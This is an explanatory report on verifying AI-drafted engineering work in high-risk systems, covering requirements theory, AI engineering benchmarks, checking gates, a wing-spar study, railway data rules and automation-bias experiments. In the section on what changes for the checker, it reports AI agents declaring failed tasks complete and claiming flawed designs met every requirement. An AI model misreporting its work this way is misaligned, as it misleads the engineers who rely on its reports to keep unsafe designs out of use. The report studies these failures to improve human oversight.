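# The expertise needed to verify AI-generated engineering work in high-risk systems

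## What checking engineering work involves, and what changes when AI produces it

Engineers check one another's work before anyone builds from it. For example, a second engineer redoes the load calculation for a bridge, or a reviewer reads the code that will close a valve in a chemical plant. For high-risk systems, whose failure can kill people, safety standards and licensing laws often require these checks and restrict who may do them.

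Part of the drafting now falls to large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and then produce text, code or drawings in answer to a written request, the prompt. The checker receives the same kind of document as before, with a different history behind it, and it is far from obvious that the old ways of checking still work on it. (AI built into a finished product, such as the vision system of a self-driving car, is a separate subject.)

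### Terms

An artefact is any product of engineering work that someone can check: a calculation, drawing, model, program, requirement or hazard analysis. Verification means checking that an artefact meets its specification, for example that a bracket has the four 13 mm holes the order called for. Validation means checking that the specification and the result are right for the real need and surroundings, for example that four bolts that fit those holes will hold the bracket under the engine's vibration. An artefact can pass verification and fail validation, as when a bracket matches its order but shears off in use.

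Any check needs an oracle, which is the source used to judge whether an output is correct. A textbook formula is enough for a simple beam, but the oracle for a control room's layout is probably an experienced operator.

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. For an infusion pump, an analyst works out what would happen to the patient if each command the pump can give came late or never came. An integrity level is a standard's grade for how much assurance a safety function needs, based on the harm its failure could cause. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, power steering typically gets the highest grade, D, and rear lights the lowest, A.

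Domain expertise is working knowledge, beyond general engineering training, of how a particular kind of system behaves, how it fails and how people use it. A structural engineer who has never worked on ships can follow every line of a hull calculation without knowing which loads act on a hull when the waves travel in the same direction as the ship.

### From a need to an artefact

The usual account of how a system can meet its specification and still do harm comes from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. According to Zave, the paper defines requirements, specifications and domain knowledge, and the relationships between them. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) explains the same idea using a lift as an example.

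He separates three descriptions. The requirement, *R*, is a condition in the world that the customer wants to be true: someone presses a button and the lift comes to that floor. The environment assertion, *E*, states what is true of the surroundings whatever the machine does. The specification, *S*, prescribes what the machine must do with the signals it can sense and send. The relation between them is

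*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where the sign ⊢ means "is enough to deduce". If the surroundings are as *E* describes them and the machine does what *S* prescribes, then *R* must follow, and nobody should need any further fact about the surroundings to show it.

The lift controller cannot detect the car's position directly, but it can read a sensor at each floor, which comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. It can also switch off the motor, after which the car coasts up another 8 inches. The specification can therefore simply require the controller to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car coast 12 inches, the controller still meets its specification and the program passes every test against it, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor. The fault is in *E*, which is no longer true because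 the car no longer coasts 8 inches.

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, traces such an argument for an automatic car handbrake. The brake should release when the driver wants to pull away. The controller cannot detect this intention, so the designers reason that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, which a sensor detects. They therefore specify that the controller shall release the brake when the sensor reads "up". On a hot day, the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the controller releases the brake even though nobody is pressing the accelerator.

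Mistakes can enter this chain in several places. The requirement may misstate the need, for example because nobody asked drivers whether they want the brake to hold a moment longer on a steep hill. An assumption about the surroundings may be false, as with the air conditioning. The reasoning may have a gap, so that the specification would not deliver the requirement even if every assumption held, for instance because it covers releasing the brake but not applying it. Or the code may depart from the specification, for example because of a wrong variable name. Verification, in the narrow sense defined above, covers only this last kind of mistake, and validation covers the rest.

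The false assumption is the hardest of these to find from a desk, because the derivation built on it can be correct. In van Lamsweerde's graver example, an A320 airliner had a serious incident while landing at Warsaw in the rain. He suggests that the cause might have been an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane sliding on a film of water can move without its wheels turning. Jackson adds that a new system changes its own surroundings, so *E* has to describe the world as it will be after installation, which makes it partly a forecast.

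This applies regardless of who or what wrote the documents. But a language model can draft the requirement, the assumptions and the specification together, and all three can be consistent with each other but wrong about the car. To find the error, a reviewer has to know about air conditioning, because rereading the documents for consistency will not reveal it.

### What AI drafts, and how well

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), an SAE paper, describes AI use in safety-critical engineering as extending to almost all tasks. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes uses in each phase of a project: models can derive requirements from regulations, propose system designs, write test cases and test scripts, and assemble the evidence for release. Engineers also ask AI for calculations, control code, first drafts of hazard analyses, and programs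 that build CAD models (editable digital models of parts). Otten and colleagues propose grading each use by how independently the model acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, a scheme they relate to the risk parameters in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. They give the highest risk grade to a model whose output goes straight into control logic without human approval.

Much of that literature describes what the models could do but does not measure what firms actually do with them. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oldenburg and the car-parts supplier DENSO, describes tools that compare a customer's new requirements with the old ones, update the system design to match and generate new tests. Parts of this workflow are already in industrial use. A single prompt covering the whole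 comparison missed many changes in documents of about 150 pages. The researchers then had the models work section by section and pooled the answers of three mid-sized open models, which together found 79% of the old sections that engineers judged relevant to the new ones. They write that larger models helped but did not remove the problem.

AI models have been strong for some time on engineering questions with written answers. In the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), the leading models failed fewer than 1% of questions, although every model scored lowest on the questions about design. Tasks that end in a working artefact are much harder. An early test, *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), set 101 design tasks in nine fields and checked the answers by simulation or with purpose-written scripts. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o3, passed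 34% of its attempts, and no model passed any task in analogue chip design.

Those models are now old. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), who work for the company gNucleus AI, tested 13 newer systems on 100 CAD tasks. In the results, which date from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score at 61%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 57%. The scores include partial credit, so 61% does not mean that 61% of the parts were right. Scores also varied widely by type of task. Opus 5.5 scored 85% on rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing, against 63% for Opus 5, which came out only in July. It scored 40% on building a part and then producing an edited version. On five of those tasks, all 13 systems failed. Two systems matched all 44 named dimensions of one connector but still got a low mark for overall shape, though the scoring can also mark down a sound shape built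 in a different way.

AI-generated control and simulation models can run and still perform poorly. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on building 101 models in Simulink, a program in which engineers build and run block diagrams of systems such as battery controllers. Each model was then run through normal operation, disturbances and faults. With the best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, 86% of attempts produced a model that ran, but the average score for engineering performance was 43 out of 100, compared with 96 for the reference models.

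*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It ran agents (language models that operate software step by step on their own) in 26 professional engineering programs. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 44.7 out of 100. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were not included. Only 6 of 168 runs succeeded when the task prescribed a route through several programs. Moving work between programs seems to be more of an obstacle there than the engineering. On four tasks that came in two versions, every run failed when the agent had to follow the prescribed route, but 13 of 28 succeeded when it could choose its own tools.

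The exact figures may soon be out of date, since scores on drawings rose 22 points between two releases a couple of months apart. The way the benchmarks differ from new design work is likely to matter for longer. In all three of the 2026 design benchmarks, people who knew the field wrote the tests in advance and had a correct solution to hand. A team designing something new has no such solution, so its checker has to supply the basis for judging whether the design is correct.

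### What changes for the checker

A reviewer who doubts a number in a colleague's calculation can ask where it came from, and the colleague will remember or admit it was a guess. A model will also answer, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the number. Otten and colleagues point out that systems engineering expects a traceable justification for every design decision, while the models give little access to their reasoning or sources. For calculations, SINTEF's *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* gives practical tests: whether an engineer can trace the mathematics to a published standard, establish which equations the model used, and defend the result in a design review.

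If the model did its calculation by writing a script, the checker can still read the script and run it again, which is more than many human calculations allow. But the reason for a choice, such as why the model used one load case and not another, tends to be missing, and that is usually what a reviewer wants to ask about.

Appearance has also become a worse guide to whether work is correct. A tidy, well-worded calculation used to be weak evidence that its author knew the subject, since producing one took knowledge and some care. Models write fluently whether or not the content is right. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the agent declared the task complete in 87% of the failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% of those of Claude Opus 5. In one failed run, a mounting hole had a role that did not match the circuit board it came from, yet the agent's final report stated that the work met every requirement.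 Cheng and colleagues saw agents report success on a design file in which a full stop had replaced a pair of colons. A compiler catches the misplaced full stop at once, but catching the mounting hole error requires a person or test with information about what the hole is for.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models can score well despite looking bad. Of 31 Simulink models that scored 70 or more, all from the best system, experts judged eight to have severely disordered layouts. Models can also resemble a known good design but fail. Of the 39 models whose structure experts judged closest to the reference, seven scored zero. A reviewer who sorts drafts by how professional or familiar they look would reject some good ones and accept some that fail.

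Someone who cannot do a fatigue calculation can now prompt a model for one and hand it in, and the draft may show more knowledge of the subject than they have. The problem may extend beyond single calculations. Jackson, writing about requirements, holds that describing a system's surroundings, and going over the description with domain experts, is a vital way for an engineer to acquire the necessary understanding and to demonstrate it. If a model writes the description, the engineer may never acquire that understanding. Otten and colleagues warn that continuous use of such tools could erode engineers' domain knowledge and critical thinking. They do not measure this effect, but the mechanism is plausible.

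A project may therefore have lost one of its two knowledgeable people without anyone deciding that it should. Previously, a mistake had to get past a producer who knew the subject and then a checker. When AI writes the draft and the prompter doesn't know the subject well enough, the checker may be the only person who could notice a false assumption. The checker may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or overlook what it omits. Thomas and Wagner also name the opposite risk, that engineers may reject sound output out of distrust and lose the tool's benefits.

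So a project that uses AI drafts has to decide who checks them. Can a person without domain expertise check the work, and if so, which parts? Can the project divide the checking among people who each know part of the subject? Jackson's scheme suggests this may be possible, since a well-made specification lets programmers reason about the software without knowing its surroundings, while people who know the surroundings reason about the requirement. The safety standards also require a checker who is independent of the producer, and the project has to decide what that checker must know.

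## Which checks need domain expertise and which do not

A program can open the CAD file of a bracket, measure the holes and compare them with the order. This check works the same way whether a senior designer, an apprentice or a language model drew the part, and the person who runs it does not need to know anything about engines.

Someone who knew about engines had to decide earlier that the bracket should have four 13 mm holes, and how far out of place a hole could be before it mattered. Formalisation means rewriting a requirement so exactly that a program can test whether an artefact meets it, and checks of this kind need domain expertise for the rewriting. The check can then run thousands of times without an expert, but if the expert got the rule wrong, every run repeats the mistake.

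### Whether the checker works and whether the rule is right

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a preprint from Queen's University Belfast, Tan (2026) distinguishes the soundness of a checker from the fidelity of a formalisation. A checker is sound if every artefact it accepts satisfies the formalisation. Fidelity is whether the formalisation captures what the requirement was for.

Suppose the order specifies holes 13 mm in diameter, but the bracket checker compares each hole's radius with that figure. The checker is unsound because it will accept holes twice the proper size. If it measures correctly but the order specifies the wrong size, the checker is sound and the error is in the formalisation.

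Different people are needed to check for these two faults. A software tester can look for the first by planting errors in a good file and seeing whether the checker rejects them, and for some checkers a mathematician can prove soundness. Neither needs to know what the bracket is for. No such proof can rule out the second fault when the requirement is written in ordinary language, as most engineering requirements are. Tan lists ways to support the claim that the formalisation matches the requirement: tracing it to the source clause by clause, trying test cases, and having someone else derive it again independently. A person with the authority then approves the formalisation, but it may still be wrong. The exception is a requirement that was exact from the start, such as a published data format, which a program can sometimes use directly as the formalisation.

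*AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026), a position paper from Loughborough University, gives an example of a requirement that is correctly written but physically impossible. The specification of SysML v2, a language for describing systems as structured models, includes a sample requirement for a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 m on a poor road. A program that checks only the language's rules will accept this requirement. But stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 27.8² / (2 × 10), or about 38.6 m/s², which is nearly four times the acceleration of gravity and more than tyres can achieve on any road.

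Most drivers would see that something was wrong with 10 m, and Claude also identified the problem when Ji asked whether the figure was consistent with the road condition. So some of the knowledge needed to spot a bad requirement is common enough for a general model to supply. Ji objects that the physics came from Claude's training, because the sample gives no derivation for the 10 m. A different tool or prompt could produce another answer, and nothing in the project's records would show which was right.

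### Who must know what under each arrangement

Tan divides a project into units of work small enough that a single method of checking suits each one. For example, a report splits into its numbers, which a program can compare with the source files, and its narrative, which an engineer has to judge. Each unit then gets one of six arrangements.

In a deterministic gate, the AI produces an artefact and a program admits it only if it meets every clause of an approved formalisation. The bracket check is an example. A domain expert has to write or approve the formalisation, and someone who understands the program has to show that it is sound. The engineer who prompts the AI needs neither kind of knowledge for the gate to work. Everything the gate admits satisfies the formalisation, as long as the program is sound and the inputs are of the kind its designers assumed. This holds however unreliable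 the AI is, since a worse model only causes more rejections. The gate may also reject good work, which wastes time but does not let a fault through. The project team has to decide in advance what follows a rejection, such as another attempt or an engineer doing the job by hand.

Such a gate is most useful where an artefact is hard to produce but easy to check, because the AI contributes little if checking its work means repeating the whole job.

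Sometimes the formalisation exists, but applying it to every artefact would take too much of an expert's time. Tan imagines a steady flow of AI-written summaries of inspection records. Each summary should contain certain fields with values in certain ranges, some of which only an engineer can confirm. In a statistical gate, engineers check a sample of the summaries, and the project uses the results to set a threshold on a signal that takes less effort to measure, such as the number of automatic tests a summary passes. Summaries above the threshold go through and the rest go to an engineer. The gate guarantees, with a stated confidence, that at most a stated share of the admitted summaries break the rules and that it admits at least a stated share of what it receives. The second condition is needed because a gate that admitted nothing would meet the first. The guarantee covers the flow as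 a whole, so any particular summary may still be wrong.

The sample has to be large. Suppose engineers check *n* independent admitted artefacts and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the project can claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 artefacts with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Only admitted artefacts count, so if the gate admits half of them, the AI has to produce about 6,000 to support the 0.1% claim. If the plan allows one error in the sample, that claim needs about 4,700 admitted artefacts. If each check took an expert 15 minutes, checking 2,995 artefacts would take about 750 hours.

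The people who label the sample need full domain expertise, because any mistake in their labels carries over into the guarantee. Someone must also know enough about statistics and the work to tell whether next year's records resemble the sample. The result applies to one version of the AI and one population of jobs, so a firm that always moved to the latest model would have to repeat much of this work several times a year. A one-off design has no population to sample from, and Tan rules out statistical gates for it.

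Much engineering work has no formalisation that anyone would trust, or falls under a regulation that requires a named person to decide. Tan describes two arrangements for such work, which differ in who produces the result. In one, the AI only advises, for instance by listing concerns about a load case, and an engineer decides. In the other, the AI drafts the document and an engineer accepts, revises or rejects it. In both, the engineer needs all the domain knowledge the question requires, because no one else supplies it.

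The guarantee for these two is limited. Where the AI advises, an authorised person produced the decision and the record labels the AI's material as advice. Where the AI drafts, nothing goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance. The project must record who that person was, on what authority they acted, what evidence they consulted and why they decided as they did. None of this makes the decision correct, and Tan does not claim that it does, or that the engineer did better with the AI than without it. A reviewer may simply have accepted a plausible draft without questioning it.

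The last two arrangements keep AI output out of the result. In the first, a firm keeps using a proven program for a job where AI would add nothing, such as comparing a calculated stress with a limit. The user must know whether the case falls within the program's validated range. The guarantee is that the program, not AI, produced the result. It does not cover whether the supports, loads and dimensions entered were right, so a specialist still has to judge those. In the second arrangement, people do the work without AI. The guarantee is only that no AI contributed, and the knowledge required is the same as before.

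Dividing the checks between a program and a human reviewer can leave part of a requirement unchecked. Once a program checks the dimensions, it is natural to tell the reviewer to look only at the rest. As Tan points out, nobody then checks any part of the requirement that is missing from both the program's rules and the reviewer's list. Deciding whether the two sets of checks cover the whole requirement takes judgement from someone who understands the whole job.

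### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the scheme on a segment of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The segment is a tapered aluminium beam 2.4 m long, fixed at one end, with four holes to save weight and three stiffeners. The analysis had to show whether the segment would yield or buckle under a load applied in either direction at its free tip.

Tan audited the records of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026, against the framework, and none of the 22 items qualified for a gate of either kind. Checks recorded as formal or statistical were, on the surviving evidence, human judgements that nobody had written down. The framework therefore counts a gate only if it already exists and is supported by evidence. If someone could write the checker but hasn't yet, a person has to accept or reject the drafts.

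For the new run, Tan fixed the tools, criteria and arrangements in advance and divided the work into 17 units:

- One unit, writing the CAD program, went through a deterministic gate.
- Six units used conventional tools, for instance to run the stress calculations.
- In four units, AI supplied a draft and Tan accepted or revised it. The acceptance criteria were one of these drafts.
- In six units, Tan made the judgement with AI advice.

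So ten of the 17 units still depended on an engineer's judgement, even in a study built to show how a gate can work.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or the reference program that Tan had adopted. The gate ran the program, measured the resulting shape and compared it with the formalisation. For example, the centre and radius of each hole had to be correct to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written a program instead, which would have had to pass the same gate.

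As Tan acknowledges, one success is little evidence of how reliable Claude is at this. The evidence about the gate is more useful, because it rejected all 15 faulty versions of the reference program that Tan made before the run. These included one with a hole 1 mm out of place, one with a missing stiffener and one with a stiffener on the wrong side. Someone who knew nothing about wings could have done most of that testing. But the 23 checks did not cover whether the geometry suited the analysis, so Tan had to judge that separately.

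Conventional programs did the rest of the calculation by the finite-element method, which divides a part into many small elements and calculates the stress in each. As the elements get smaller, the calculated stress should approach a fixed value. If it keeps changing, the analyst does not yet know the stress. Tan used three meshes, ranging from 3,218 to 47,046 elements, and decided beforehand to accept a stress result only if it changed by no more than 5% between the two finer meshes.

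The evaluation program returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, so the decision went to Tan. The highest stress used in the criteria was 246.5 MPa, in the flanges (the wide plates along the top and bottom of the beam), where the aluminium yields at 469 MPa. The medium mesh had given 182.6 MPa, a change of 25.9%. The stress in the stiffeners changed by 16.4%. Only the web, the upright plate between the flanges, met the convergence rule, with a change of 3.5%. The buckling criteria passed. They required a buckling load of at least 1.5 times the applied load, and the calculated loads were 4.8 and 12.1 times, which both barely changed between meshes.

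An inexperienced engineer who saw 246 against a limit of 469 might well have wrongly passed the part. The convergence rule, which was specialist knowledge written down in advance, prevented this and would have worked the same way whoever ran the analysis.

The same rules also had a gap. Tan had expected an unreliable stress peak at the clamped end of the beam and had excluded the first 20 cm from the flange measurement. In the run, the highest remaining stress appeared at the other end, in the corner where the load enters, which the rules did not allow for. Interpreting this required an engineer. Tan examined the flanges without the last 20 cm at either end and found that the stress changed by only 0.2%, which suggests that the problem lies at the ends. A similar check did not resolve the doubt about the stiffeners, where the stress still changed by 13%. Tan left the criteria unchanged, recorded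 the gap as a limitation of the formalisation, and deferred any correction to a new version.

The gap did no harm here because it made the rules too strict, which sent the question to a person. If the rules had left out a load instead, they would have been too lenient, and the part would have passed without anyone checking it again.

The study covers one case, and a single author devised the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the gate's code and made all the judgements. Nobody repeated the stress calculations independently, and the study has no comparison with engineers doing the same job without AI. It can show that the scheme is workable for a small analysis, but it does not measure how many errors the scheme would catch or how much work it would save.

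### A railway company's rules

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a similar division of labour at CLEARSY, a French company that builds safety-critical railway systems. ETCS, the European train control system, uses data about the track, such as gradients, speed limits and the positions of balises (beacons fixed between the rails), to calculate how far and how fast a train may go. Wrong data can be as dangerous as wrong software. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators recommended that assessors of ETCS data validation make explicit use of testing and formal proof.

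With Claude's help, the team catalogued 147 rules from the European specifications. A program can check 43 of them from a model of the track alone. The other 104 depend on information such as the exact encoding of the messages, the behaviour of the train's onboard computer, or operating procedures. So far the team has formalised 22 of the 43. Claude wrote those 22 and another 60 rules about good engineering practice and consistent data. A conventional program already certified for verifying safety-related railway software then applies these 82 rules to the data.

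One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 m apart. The formal version compares only balises on the same section of track, where a section runs from one node of the track model to the next, so it misses two balises that are 3 m apart with a node between them. The team lists distances across nodes among the rules it still has to write. But a reviewer who was good at logic and new to railways could find nothing wrong with the formula and never think of this case.

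Claude made mistakes of its own. In some drafts, it confused a position measured along one section with a position on the whole network. It also wrote one simulation scenario that was correct in form but that the railway simulator rejected on loading. Lecomte and Germain report that their tools or a reviewer caught these errors.

They also ran 42 of the rules on a set of track data with deliberately planted errors. Seven rules reported a violation, each matching a planted error, and 28 reported none. For the remaining seven, the data contained nothing to test, and the program reports this separately so that no one mistakes it for a pass. The test is evidence that the rules can detect the violations they describe, but it cannot show that the rules correctly express what the specifications mean.

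At CLEARSY, a signalling engineer and a specialist in the mathematical language check that the rules cover the right clauses and interpret them correctly. The language specialist also reviews each formula. When a rule reports an error, they have to decide whether the data or the rule is at fault. Lecomte and Germain say this review is needed because "a wrong rule lets errors through". The review was still under way when they wrote, and they have not yet reported how many of Claude's rules the reviewers rejected. That figure would show better than the seeded test how far a model can help with formalisation.

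The approach still makes economic sense because the company pays for each rule once and can apply it to every new line, while the amount of data grows with each kilometre of track.

### A beam and a hoist

The following example is an illustration and leaves out all safety factors. An engineer asks a model to check a steel floor beam 6 m long. The beam is simply supported, which means that it rests freely on a support at each end, and it carries 10 kN on every metre of its length. Its section modulus, a measure of how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending, is 200 cm³, and the steel yields at 275 MPa. The bending moment is greatest in the middle:

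*M* = *wL*² / 8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kNm

Dividing by the section modulus *Z* gives the stress:

*σ* = *M* / *Z* = 45 kNm / 200 cm³ = 225 MPa

This is below 275 MPa, so the beam passes.

The people who will use the building intend to hang a hoist from the middle of the beam, and nobody has put it in the specification. Fully loaded, it adds 20 kN at midspan. That increases the moment by *PL* / 4 = 20 × 6 / 4 = 30 kNm, to 75 kNm, and the same formula now gives 375 MPa. The beam fails. (An ordinary I-beam of this size would give way completely at roughly 63 kNm.)

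A program that repeats the calculation will get 225 MPa, which is correct for the beam as specified, but the specification leaves out a load that will hang from the beam. A second structural engineer working from the same brief will get the same result, however independent and well qualified. So will a second AI model, although it might flag that the brief doesn't say whether anything will hang from the beam. A structural engineer who has worked on factories would probably ask, because workshops often have hoists. The maintenance supervisor could have found the error at once, without being able to follow the calculation, because the supervisor knows that the fitters will have to lift motors out of the machine below.

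In Tan's terms, a checker for this beam can be sound, since the design satisfies every clause of the formalisation. The fault is in the formalisation's fidelity, because it leaves out a load. The missing load is also an example of a requirement that nobody checks. If the program checks the stresses and the reviewer is told to check the connections and the drawings, no one is assigned to check whether the list of loads is complete.

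### What gates can do for a less specialised engineer

*Can we digitally engineer expertise for the masses?*, an article by the software research company Galois from the early period of ChatGPT, argues that AI models had not fulfilled the hope of letting many more people do engineering work that used to need a specialist. An expert had to review, interpret and filter the models' output, so the shortage of experts had only moved to a different point in the process.

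A good gate answers that objection within the scope of its rules. An expert writes a rule once, and people who could not have written it benefit each time it runs. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system in which software projects import shared libraries of such rules. In one project, the system rejected a delivery that did not identify its tests, under a rule the project had not written itself. This is a company's report on its own product, and Gorinevski accepts that the system does not block errors in the rules themselves.

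Tan derives a condition for when a gate improves on the way people worked before. It applies to recurring jobs, and it assumes that rejected jobs go to a fallback that does as well on them as the old process would have done. For a sound deterministic gate, the change in the share of results that meet the real requirement is

*P*(*E*) × (*q* − *γ*)

where *P*(*E*) is the share of drafts that the gate admits, *q* is the error rate the old process would have had on those same jobs, and *γ* is the share of admitted drafts that satisfy the rules but miss the requirement. Suppose engineers working in the old way would have got 2% of such beams wrong. If 0.5% of the admitted designs have a problem that the rules leave out, such as a hoist, the gate is an improvement. If 3% do, it makes things worse.

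Neither the reliability of the AI nor the skill of the person prompting it affects the bracket directly, which supports the hopeful view. Much then depends on *γ*, which Tan warns may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly. Under the old process, an engineer who visits the site before calculating the beam may also notice where a hoist would go, and a project that replaces the visit with a gate loses that chance.

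If a required check recalculates the stress, an engineer from another field could let a model choose the steel section and be confident that it would carry the listed loads. The check would catch a wrong section modulus or a unit error. An experienced structural engineer could add a rule that no beam in an industrial building passes until the user has stated what will hang from it and named the person who confirmed this. Following that rule would probably have revealed the hoist. The user would not need to know structural engineering to do this, only to ask the maintenance supervisor. But if the user typed "nothing" without asking, the beam would still pass.

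In the system that Lecomte and Germain plan, the gate would replace expertise in formal methods, but the signalling engineer would still need to know about railways. The engineer would ask for a change in plain language, the AI would propose it, and the program would check the affected rules before the engineer confirmed it.

The rule about hanging loads exists only because someone thought of hoists. If another client put a row of water tanks on the floor above, the rule would not catch them, because it covers only loads that hang from the beam. Gates therefore suit familiar work best, such as ordinary floor beams and railway track data, where experts have already met most of the ways to go wrong and written them down. A less specialised engineer can do such work with AI and a well-made gate, provided a specialist has decided which jobs are ordinary enough for it.

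## What experiments show about experts and non-experts checking AI output

Gates leave much to people, as in Tan's wing-spar study, and this works only if those people notice when the AI is wrong.

Researchers test how well people check AI output by giving them output known to contain errors. Some use mistakes the AI made, while others plant errors, known as seeded faults, as Tan did to test the gate. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that checkers reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error.

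Most of these experiments come from medicine and education. Grading a radiology image is quite different from reviewing a 60-page hazard analysis, so the percentages won't apply to safety engineering, though the differences between groups of checkers are more likely to.

### Code review and other engineering work

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the experiment closest to engineering. They planted 48 faults, from misleading comments to logic errors, in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, each reviewed up to three programs: one without help, one with a GPT-4 review to start from, and one with a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the developers that an AI had generated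 it.

Working alone, developers found a median of 50% of the faults. With GPT-4's review they also found 50%, although the review already included 42% on average. With a complete list of the faults, they usually reported all of them. In both assisted conditions, they added little to what they were given, partly because they searched mainly in the places already identified.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably find more of the faults. In the condition with the complete list, which roughly simulates a better model, the reviews were much better, but the developers saved no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

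Years of experience made no significant difference to whether a developer found a fault. This is weak evidence about domain expertise, since everyone had programmed for at least three years and the researchers had chosen programs that any experienced developer could follow, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. One fault that GPT-4 missed made the program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8. Any programmer knows that hexadecimal means base 16, but wouldn't know from programming alone that a pressure alarm set at 8 bar should have been set at 16.

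Other evidence from engineering is not experimental. For *Controlling Context* (2025), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed hardware and software engineers who design computer chips. The paper asks how people in such precise work can stay alert to errors as the tools become more accurate, and concludes that one of the engineers' largest difficulties is controlling the context in which the tool works. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes a physicist and an AI exploring designs for a particle detector. The physicist caught a factor-of-two error, a circular argument about how to monitor one instrument, and several mismatched technologies. One would hope a specialist would catch such mistakes, but nobody had planted errors, so there is no way to tell how many the physicist missed.

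### How much experience helps when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

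*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that all three groups graded about 80% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. The most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got over half of these cases wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the suggestions.

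Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, did include that comparison. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. (Good praise is specific and credits effort rather than talent.) Everyone first completed a short training module with guidelines and examples. GPT-4 then supplied verdicts on cases the researchers had selected so that 80% of its verdicts were correct. The table shows how often participants answered incorrectly when GPT-4 was wrong.

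| What participants saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighted text | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

Even without AI, tutors and non-tutors did only about as well as a coin toss on the cases the AI got wrong. People also find these cases hard, so human checkers were weakest where the project needed them most. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised the share of wrong answers to 70% for tutors and 80% for non-tutors, averaged over the four AI displays.

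Over all the cases, however, the non-tutors scored higher than the tutors, at 75% correct against 71%. They followed the AI more often, and it was usually right. The published averages imply that, with AI help, non-tutors answered correctly about 89% of the time when the AI was right, and tutors about 82%. If neither group changed its behaviour, the tutors would score higher only when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

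That comparison counts every mistake equally, but no safety engineer would do so, because accepting an unsound calculation may kill people, while rejecting a sound one means some hours of rework. On the same figures, the tutors were the better checkers if accepting a wrong verdict is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The comparison is still a weak test of expertise, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, did no better than the others.

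In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) set a task more like reviewing a document against a list of criteria. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each criterion and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not disclose that some of its scores had been altered by two points or more.

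The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. The study had no non-expert group for comparison. The researchers also discarded any planted error that a viewer could find only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair to the participants, but it excluded the kind of error that an engineering project needs a domain expert to find, such as the missing hoist in the beam example.

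### Automation bias and persuasive evidence

Both forms of automation bias appear in these experiments. The radiologists acted on wrong advice, and the developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to overlook faults the review had omitted. The second kind of error is harder to notice because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards.

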